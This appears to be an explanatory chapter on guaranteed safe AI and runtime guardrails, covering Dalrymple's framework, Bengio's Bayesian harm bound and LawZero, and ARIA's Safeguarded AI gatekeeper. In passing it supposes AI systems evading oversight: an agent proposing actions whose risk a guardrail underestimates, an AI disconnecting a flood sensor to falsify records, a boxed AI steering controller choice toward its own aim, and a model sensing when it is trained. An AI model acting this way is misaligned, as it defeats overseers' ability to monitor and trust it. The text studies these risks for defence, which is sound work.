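Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes both Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, went on to fund a programme based on it. Under their definition, a system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier, and these meet three conditions:

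- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably approaches the right answer with more computing.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where possible.

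In the formal version, the policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses actions from its observations, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier V calculates a range that contains this score, and the system passes if the range meets the agreed standard.

Suppose an AI controls a reservoir, the score is the probability that the reservoir doesn't flood within a year, and the authorities require at least 99.9%. The system passes if the verifier returns a range of 99.95% to 100%, but fails if the range is 99% to 100%, even though the true probability may be high enough. The world model can be uncertain too. If engineers know only that a pump fails between one and three times in 1,000 starts, the model can include every rate in that range, and the guarantee must hold for all of them.

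The AI itself can remain a black box, as it can with a runtime monitor. Some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't simply stop when a check fails, so they also need a trustworthy backup controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest eight applications. In one, an AI translates C programs into Rust. The specification requires the Rust version to behave like the original and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model has to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, an AI designs interventions to stabilise the climate, which requires a model of how the climate would respond to each one. Both applications fit the definition, but only the translation task is close to what engineers already verify.

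Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show why testing isn't enough. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for calculating risks with models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge designers also rely on tested materials and generous safety margins.

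### Three scales of ambition

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. At level 0, a system has no explicit world model, no specification or no quantitative guarantee. The table applies some of the higher levels to an AI that runs a city's water supply:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a neural network that simulates the supply but that nobody can inspect | 3: a causal model with probabilities that experts have fully checked | 4: equations for the pipes and pumps, with a proof that they are a sound abstraction of physical law |
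| Specification | 1: a panel of people judges whether the supply is safe | 4: a logical formula in which a neural network decides what counts as "drinkable" | 7: everything that people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: a procedure that would cover every possible case if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5 of the world-model scale, no world model is used, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. This suits claims that concern only the program, such as "the program never outputs the operator's password". At level 10 of the verifier scale, the proof is short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people can rely on a simple proof checker instead of reading the proof. They regard level 8, where the verifier can stop after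 a limited time and report how much it has left unchecked, as the minimum for a strong guarantee.

The scales measure how much safety each method would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to build. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level elsewhere. For example, a level 9 proof about the water supply provides little assurance if its level 1 world model predicts the pressure wrongly. One system can also combine several levels by using a rigorous model of the pumps and a looser one of how residents use water.

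Experts can't write models of very complex systems entirely by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could draft them as probabilistic programs, which people can read and correct. Another option is to learn many rival theories from data and weight each by how well it explains the data. Yoshua Bengio has developed this approach into a method for forecasting harm.

### What a "sound abstraction" requires

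A level 4 world model is a simplified description that allows everything the underlying physics allows. Leaving probabilities aside, let f(x) be the state that follows the detailed physical state x, let a(x) be the simplified description of x, and let g(s) be the set of simplified states that the model allows after s. The model is a sound abstraction if, for every x:

a(f(x)) ∈ g(a(x))

In words, if physics runs for one step and someone then describes the result in simplified terms, the simplified model must have allowed that result.

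For the water tank, x would give the position and motion of every molecule, and a(x) would be the volume in litres. While the valve is shut, the model allows the level to stay the same or fall, which covers evaporation and people drawing water. But if 100 litres of water warm from 20°C to 60°C, they expand to about 101.5 litres, and the tank overflows even though no water has entered. The model is therefore not a sound abstraction of a tank that can heat up. The engineer could add thermal expansion and a limit on temperature, but would then have to prove from the laws of physics that nothing else can raise the level.

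A sound model can still be useless. For example, a model that lets the level jump to any value at any moment includes every physically possible behaviour, but no controller can be proved safe in it. The engineer needs a model that includes everything that can happen but rules out enough impossible behaviour to make a proof possible.

For larger systems, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building such models in layers, as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They expect the computation to be immense. Physical theories are accurate only under certain conditions, so the specification would have to keep the system within them.

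They don't expect to derive human behaviour from physics, so the model would include a range of possible behaviour for each person, and the guarantee would have to hold for the whole range. This leads to the same difficulty as modelling a busy street for a self-driving car. A range that covers everything residents might do includes everyone opening their taps at once, and it may then be impossible to maintain the water pressure.

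### How small errors add up

As in the water tank example, an error rate of at most 0.001 per step guarantees only about 37% confidence over 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, or about one in 52 million for a year of one-minute steps.

The real system may do better than this bound. Many modelling errors are harmless, such as an unexpected extra litre when the tank is half empty. The calculation also assumes that each step brings a new chance of error. If the model instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong from the start, and otherwise stays right, the bound remains 99.9% however long the system runs.

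Engineers have to measure the world model's error rate, but an AI that plans ahead can make the measured rate misleading. If the AI compares millions of plans and chooses the one with the best predicted result, it will tend to choose plans whose results the model overestimates. This is Goodhart's law again, with the model's prediction as the proxy. A model could be very accurate in ordinary operation and still be wrong about the plan the AI chooses.

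Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong. They also suggest authorising an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps. After ten such periods, it falls to 37% unless the checks between them detect errors or lead to a better model.

### DNA and the limits of biology

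Critics of these proposals doubt that anyone can build the necessary world models. Much of the argument concerns DNA synthesis machines, which assemble DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

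A proof of either claim would require a theory of how every possible sequence could affect the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the same objection. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding a safety proof to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

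However, both proposals also include narrower checks that require no model of the body:

| Requirement for the machine | What a proof would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing that could harm people | A theory of how every sequence affects the body | The theory could be wrong |
| Make no sequence on a list of known pathogens | A list and a reliable way to compare sequences | Someone could design a new pathogen, or order harmless-looking pieces and join them |
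| Make nothing without an approved signature | A secure signature system | The people who sign could make a mistake |

The biological objection is convincing against the first requirement, but the other two concern only text, signatures and the machine. They could prevent some attacks without anyone having to predict what a virus does, though they are much weaker guarantees than "provably safe for humans".

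Even the narrow proofs apply only if the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, and a manufacturer might have made an error or hidden a backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack on a chip in which a tiny hidden component gradually charges when the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually gives the attacker access. They recommend secure factories, records of where each part has been, and designs that are easy to inspect, which would extend the trusted base to the whole supply chain.

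Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that proof certificates will support international agreements, much as inspections support nuclear treaties, by letting countries verify each other's AI systems without needing much trust. Any country could check a certificate, but it would still need inspectors or trusted hardware to find out whether the certificate describes the system actually in a foreign data centre.

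### Unknown starting conditions and unavoidable assumptions

A correct model also needs accurate information about the present. In 2024, researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. No one can gather that much information about the people an AI will interact with.

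Some proofs avoid this problem by covering a range of starting conditions. If the tank's gauge may read up to three litres low, the engineer can lower the threshold from 90 to 87 litres without knowing the exact level. The proof also doesn't have to simulate the future, because the tank has a simple invariant. No known invariant would show how a person will respond to a chatbot's advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

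- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- An AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably. If such AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model states them openly.

Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee from overstating what is known, but may make it too weak to be useful. The argument about dangerous plans is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

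Test results do depend on assumptions. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a crash, the result applies to later driving only if conditions stay similar. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. But some assumptions are much easier to check than others. An engineer can measure the flow through a pipe in an afternoon, while checking a model of how a society will react to a new technology may take decades.

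Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework merely moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues see a benefit in writing the assumptions down formally, since regulators and the public can then challenge them. Formalisation adds more in the tank example, where the model gives an exact threshold that a list of dangers would not. It adds less for a chatbot that might mislead voters, because the hardest part is deciding what counts as misleading, which formal notation doesn't make easier.

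### Whether verified software can compete

Hatfield-Dodds also considers it impossible to verify the parameters of modern AI models directly. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, while the largest network at the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. He adds that treating the computer's rounded numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant.

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a verifier to check each output, and Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code, so neither proposal depends on verifying all those parameters. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks will remain.

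Tegmark and Omohundro expect a verified program extracted from a neural network to perform as well as the network, because they think the network has no advantage once training is over. They note that networks do worse than traditional methods at some simple tasks, such as estimating values between known data points. This is weak evidence about translation or conversation, where programmers writing rules by hand have never come close to matching a language model. Extracting a verified program that performs as well as a language model would be much stronger evidence.

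Another dispute is over whether an AI can be kept as only a tool. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI to find proofs by letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it learns nothing about the outside world beyond mathematics and computer science. Hatfield-Dodds argues that tools in general don't stay tools, because a user can turn a capable system into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat. This is less of a concern for a system trained only on mathematics than for one that can plan a robot's movements. Provably compliant hardware could block the extra code, but only if everyone used such hardware.

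The two sides agree on more than the talk's title suggests. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one of several approaches to safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a mixture of methods, including ordinary testing. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easy-to-state requirements, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

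### Rice's theorem and the universal verifier

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no verification program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or no program has.

To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker that determined whether a program would ever delete a file. Take any program P that doesn't delete files, and add an instruction at the end to delete one. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in every case.

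Even experts can find it hard to tell what a short program will do. For example, a program could test the odd numbers in order and delete a file if it finds one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Mathematicians have searched for such a number for centuries without finding one or proving that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever delete the file.

The theorem applies to a verifier that must give the right answer about every program. A useful verifier can answer "don't know" and reject whatever it can't verify. Engineers can then design programs that are easy to check. For example, a program always finishes if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and nothing else can make the program run indefinitely. Proof-carrying code requires the supplier to find the proof, so the recipient only has to check it.

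Rejecting every program that lacks a safety proof means rejecting some safe ones. This hardly matters for the water tank, because its owner can choose another controller. It matters more if the most useful AI systems are also the ones nobody can verify, as Hatfield-Dodds expects. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether this expectation is correct, because it concerns all possible programs rather than the ones engineers choose to build.

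### Can a safe and trusted system be an AGI?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar argument to prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Safe:** it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that it is safe.
- **AGI:** it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

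Their main example is an AI system, A, that judges whether programs always finish. In the simplest case, A always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs forever. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that works as follows:

1. G asks A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers "yes", G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered "yes", that answer would be wrong. Since A is safe, it never answers "yes", and G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this short proof, so people can solve a problem that A can't, which means that A is not an AGI under the definitions.

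The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may run forever. Developers could teach an improved system, A′, the right answer about G, but someone could then write a new program that consults A′. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also consider a weaker form of safety, which only requires the system's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system never gives an answer about it.

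The result depends heavily on the definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that correctly explained how to make a poison would count as safe. A system that fails on even one problem does not count as an AGI, even if it outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems, and that a system might have all three properties under looser definitions.

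People who trust A can take its safety as a premise and prove that G stops. Without that premise, they can prove only that G stops if A is safe. The difficulty also arises from asking a system about its own answer, and people can face the same problem. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false. If she stays silent, her friend Bob can truthfully say that she didn't answer "no", but this doesn't make him more intelligent than Alice. Similarly, a second trusted AI could correctly report that G stops.

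For guaranteed safe AI, the theorem means that any verifier that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. G is one of these safe programs, because it runs the verifier and does the opposite of its prediction. A company that wants approval for its AI can submit a design that doesn't do this.

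## A cautious forecast of harm from many scientific theories

A guarantee based on one world model can fail if that model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many rival models, which they call theories, and blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts too much harm.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If most members see no danger, a vote may approve an action that the correct member knows to be harmful. Following the most worried member prevents this, because the correct member's estimate of harm can't be higher than the highest estimate on the committee. In practice, some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the method excludes those that fit it badly.

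The result is a runtime monitor that forecasts the risk of each action when the AI proposes it, so nobody has to check every possible situation in advance.

### Choosing the plausible theories

A theory gives a probability for every possible observation and for the harm that a proposed action might cause. Its prior is the probability that the system assigns to it before seeing any data, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. For a theory τ and data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

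P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′)

The sum runs over all the theories. A theory therefore gains probability if it made the observed data more likely than its rivals did.

Suppose an AI that manages a reservoir wants to open a gate. It considers three theories about the gate and gives each a prior of 1/3. The records of past openings are 10 times as probable if the gate is sound as if it is worn, and 90 times as probable as if someone assembled it wrongly. This gives:

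| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of a flood | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The gate is worn | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The gate is wrongly assembled | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average forecast is the sum of the last column, about 0.012. Most of it comes from the least probable theory.

To find the plausible theories, the system ranks all the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The caution parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values are more cautious. The bound on harm is the highest prediction among the theories the system keeps.

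- **With α = 0.05**, the second theory stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The third goes because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is 0.02.
- **With α = 0.005**, the third theory stays too, because 0.01 is more than 0.005 × 1. The bound is 0.9.

If the operators accept a flood risk of up to 5%, the AI may open the gate in the first case but not in the second. The rule can be less cautious than averaging. With α = 0.1, only the first theory remains, and the bound of 0.001 is less than a tenth of the average forecast.

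### A guarantee for independent data

The first main result covers observations that all come from the same source and don't affect one another, like repeated rolls of a die. The theories must be distinct, and there can be infinitely many as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true theory must be among them, with a prior above zero.

Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. Suppose the gate really sticks on one opening in ten, while a rival theory predicts one in five. After 200 openings, the odds in favour of the true theory will typically have grown about 1,500-fold.

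Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the system can get a safe bound by multiplying each theory's posterior by the harm it predicts and using the forecast of the theory with the largest product. Let p_c and h_c be that cautious theory's posterior and predicted harm, and p_t and h_t those of the true theory:

1. p_c × h_c ≥ p_t × h_t, because the cautious theory has the largest product.
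2. p_t ≥ p_c, because the true theory has the highest posterior.
3. Therefore h_c ≥ h_t, so the forecast is at least as high as the true risk.

In the reservoir example, the wrongly assembled gate has the largest product, so the forecast is 0.9. The theorem shows that such forecasts are eventually high enough, but not how many observations this takes.

### A guarantee when actions affect the data

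An AI's actions influence what it observes later, so its data are not independent and the true theory may never become the most probable one. If two theories differ only in what they predict when the gate opens fully, and the AI never opens it fully, no amount of data will distinguish them.

The second main result relies on the weaker fact that the data are unlikely to greatly reduce the true theory's posterior probability. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that this posterior ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ. If the prior is 1/3, for example, the posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 1/300.

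The proof considers W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. W rises when something happens that the rival theories predicted better, but such events are rare enough under the true theory that W doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its current price, an investor could buy it, sell it if it reached that point, and make a profit on average. Because W doesn't rise on average, no such profit is possible, so W, which starts at 3, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 300.

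It follows that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set of plausible theories at every step. When it does, the highest forecast from any theory in the set is never below the true risk. The true theory still needs a prior above zero, but the theories no longer have to be distinct.

In the reservoir example, α = 0.05 gives a guarantee that holds with a probability of at least 85%. Lowering α to 0.005 raises this to 98.5%, but it also raises the bound on the probability of flooding from 2% to 90%. A realistic system would consider far more than three theories. If the true theory's prior were one in a million, 99% confidence would require α to be below one in a hundred million. A theory with a posterior of only one in ten million could then be enough to block an action.

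### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The program had ten options and could see ten yes-or-no features of each. An option's average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list, and each actual reward varied randomly around that average.

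If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The program's goal of earning high rewards therefore conflicted with the need to avoid explosions, much as profit can conflict with safety. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every option.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the program began by treating them all as equally probable. It updated their posteriors after each reward and tended to choose options with high expected rewards. The guardrails rejected any option whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes for each setting:

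| Guardrail's estimate | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, which a real system wouldn't know | almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 10% | generally higher than with averaging |
| Average over all theories | none at low limits, many at higher ones | generally lower than with the true risk |
| Highest forecast in the plausible set, α near 0 | few | low |
| Highest forecast in the plausible set, α near 1 | many | higher, until early explosions cut it short |
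| Forecast from the rule for independent data | few | low |

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the more complex rule, at least on a problem this small. Small risks also add up here, as modelling errors do. If each of twenty-five actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

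A separate test had no guardrail or explosions. For larger values of α, the highest forecast in the set was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the safer options. When an option had a 50% chance of exploding, the highest forecast was usually too low at large values of α.

### Missing theories, approximations and false records

The theorems fail if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%. In about a third of runs of 400 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 20. A difference of 20 makes one theory over 3,000 times as probable as the other, although both are wrong. If the tossing never stops, the posterior will keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Similarly, if the real danger to the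 reservoir is a crack in the dam, three theories about the gate can't provide a reliable bound.

A broad list is more likely to include the true theory, but it makes the calculation harder. The program in the experiment could calculate every posterior exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious theories. If the search missed the wrongly assembled gate, the bound would fall from 0.9 to 0.02. An agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

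In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that these estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power, even without more data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guardrail safer. However, even an exact posterior can't reveal a danger missing from both the theories and the data.

The method also needs a definition of harm. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and is compatible with the causal definition from either Richens and colleagues or Beckers and colleagues. If people state the definition in ordinary language, different theories can represent different interpretations of it, so the guardrail could act on the most cautious plausible one. Turning such language into events with probabilities remains an open problem.

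Even a good definition depends on reliable records. One theory might predict floods, while another predicts the flood sensor's reports. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works. But if the AI disconnects the sensor and a flood follows, the records favour the second theory, and the system may learn that opening the gate is safe once the sensor is off. With a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the plausible set until the first false record. If disconnecting the sensor counts as harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

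Caution can also block safe actions, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data while wrongly predicting harm. Blocking an action prevents the system from observing what would have happened, so a false prediction of harm can persist. Other evidence can sometimes correct it. Suppose a sound or worn gate always passes an inspection, while a wrongly assembled one passes only 10% of the time. If the gate passes, the third theory's posterior falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. It drops out of the set even with α = 0.005, and the bound returns to 0.02. Where no inspection is possible, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

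### Scientist AI and LawZero

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with twelve colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It could speed up researchers' work and serve as a guardrail for AI systems that do pursue goals. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop this approach.

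TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore plans to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

LawZero's most substantial result so far is a theoretical safety case for the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, presented in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). This predictor would approximate the posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language, and its training would differ from that of today's language models in two main ways.

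First, the training data would separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the claim appeared there. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, and would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The paper lists requirements for converting data into this form but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

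Second, under the proposal, the predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data, so training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. If training did reward those effects, the predictor could learn to make predictions that cause themselves to come true. For example, its prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money, which could then make the bank fail.

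A separate program would decide whether to release each answer. It would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withhold it if the increase was too large. This guardrail uses the average over theories instead of the most alarming plausible theory. In the reservoir example, it would use a flood risk of 1.2%, not 90%. If the risk with the gate shut were 0.1%, opening the gate would multiply the odds of a flood by about 12, and the guardrail would block the opening only if its limit were 12 or lower.

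The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands according to their training scores and prove that, at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that C exists. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, which the paper argues but doesn't prove. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

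Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single flaw, such as failing to recognise slow manipulation, could cause thousands of them.

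The safety case also excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and attacks through carefully worded questions. It measures risk by the posterior, so it leaves out dangers that the data don't reveal. A 2024 forum post described the aim of the Bayesian oracle paper as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety", and the description fits the 2026 paper equally well.

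Researchers could test the argument's claim that R is small by training many predictors from different random starting points and looking for dangerous ones with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The experimental work on LawZero's research page concerns existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. One kind of disturbance is common in training, so a model might use it to tell whether it is being trained. That possibility matters for safety tests, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist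 AI at scale.

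## The Safeguarded AI programme: a government test of the idea

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. It set out to test an arrangement in which an AI controller needs a proof before it may run at all. This is stricter than Bengio's guardrail, which would estimate the risk of each action when an AI proposes it. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework.

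The original plan had three strands. The first would build software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second, on machine learning, would adapt the most advanced AI models to use that software. The third would test the results in fields such as electricity, telecommunications and clinical trials. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning strand and shifted the applications towards cybersecurity.

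### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals for the machine-learning strand, describes how the parts would fit together. For a reservoir, the steps might be:

1. Engineers write a world model of the river, the weather and the gates, and a specification that limits the risk of flooding. AI assistants with no more than human-level abilities help them.
2. A much more advanced AI trains a controller for the gates and produces a proof certificate. This AI may be too dangerous to use directly, so it works in a secure "box".
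3. A proof checker tests the certificate. The controller may run only if the certificate proves that the risk is below the agreed limit.
4. While the controller runs, a monitor compares events with the world model. If the safety check fails, a backup controller takes over.

ARIA uses the term "gatekeeper" for the combination of the world model, the specification, and the AI components that propose controllers and produce guarantees. The backup controller gives up some performance for a guarantee that holds in more situations. At the reservoir, it might keep the water level low, which wastes water but leaves room for storm water.

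The certificate would also have to show that the solution is unique, because if several controllers met the requirements equally well, the boxed AI could choose among them to serve some aim of its own.

As with proof-carrying code, the operators don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but the guarantee fails if the engineers underestimate how fast the river can rise.

ARIA also wanted to answer the economic objection that certified systems would cost too much to compete with ordinary AI. It aimed for certified controllers to beat uncertified ones, such as language-model agents, on performance and robustness.

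### Harm compared with doing nothing

A fixed limit on risk can rule out helpful actions. Suppose a storm is coming and a reservoir has a 4% chance of flooding a town if nobody touches the gates. An AI's plan would reduce this to 1%. A rule that allowed only plans with a flood risk below 0.1% would reject the plan and leave the town with the 4% risk.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, suggests a different kind of limit. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A simple version is:

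P(harm | controller) − P(harm | nothing) ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1 percentage points, the storm plan passes, because it reduces the risk by three points. On a calm day, when the risk without action is 0.01%, a plan with a 1% risk fails.

This formula allows an AI to cause some floods if it prevents more. If the 1% consists entirely of cases where opening the gates floods a town that would otherwise have stayed dry, the plan prevents a flood in 4% of cases and causes one in another 1%. The formula counts only the net effect, whereas the causal definition from Richens and colleagues would count the 1% as harm. Ammann's thesis refers to counterfactual queries, which could make this distinction. ARIA's 2025 call was mainly concerned with harm that the AI itself would cause, and the storm plan fails under that stricter reading of harm.

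"Doing nothing" also needs a careful definition. Electricity supply must match demand from moment to moment, so an uncontrolled grid would soon black out, and almost any controller would look safe by comparison. The grid's existing control system would be a more useful baseline.

### A score that limits the risk

Several of the certificates that the programme studies assign a number to every state of a system. The simplest, a barrier certificate, assigns zero or less to every starting state and a number above zero to every unsafe state. If no permitted step can take the number from zero or less to above zero, the system can never become unsafe. For the original water tank, the number could be the level minus 100, and the invariant would be the set of states where that number is zero or less.

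Where chance makes complete safety impossible, engineers can use a supermartingale, a score that never rises on average. Suppose a score has these properties:

- It is never negative.
- It starts at 0.02.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, its average value after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 2%. If we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average score after n steps is at most 0.02, because the score starts at 0.02 and never rises on average. If p is the probability that a run becomes unsafe within n steps, then a share p of the runs score at least 1 and the rest score at least 0, so the average is at least p. Therefore p is at most 0.02. This holds for every n, so the 2% limit also holds over unlimited time.

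Suppose the level in the water tank is now equally likely to rise or fall by one litre each minute. A run starts at 51 litres. It ends safely if the level falls to 50 and counts as unsafe if the level reaches 100. If x is the level, the score (x − 50)/50 has all four properties. It is 0.02 at the start and 1 at 100 litres. At 60 litres it is 0.2, and a minute later it is either 0.22 or 0.18, so the average is still 0.2.

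The 2% limit doesn't weaken with time, unlike the step-by-step bound for modelling errors, because the score already accounts for everything that might happen later. But the limit still depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the level actually rises with a probability of 51% instead of the modelled 50%, the true risk more than doubles, to about 4.5%.

The score now rises by 0.0004 a minute on average, so it limits the risk only over a fixed period and no longer for all time. The risk within an hour is at most 0.02 + 60 × 0.0004, or 4.4%, but the limit for a day is about 60%, which is of little use. A different score, starting at about 0.045, would give a permanent limit, but someone has to find it.

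Nobody could expect to find a good score by hand for a large system, such as a power grid partly controlled by neural networks. Ammann's thesis proposes training a neural network to produce the score. A verifier must then check that the score has the required properties in every relevant state, much as the tools in the Cersyve benchmark do. If the check fails, the AI can use the counterexample to improve its next attempt. This works only if the network is small enough for the verifier to handle.

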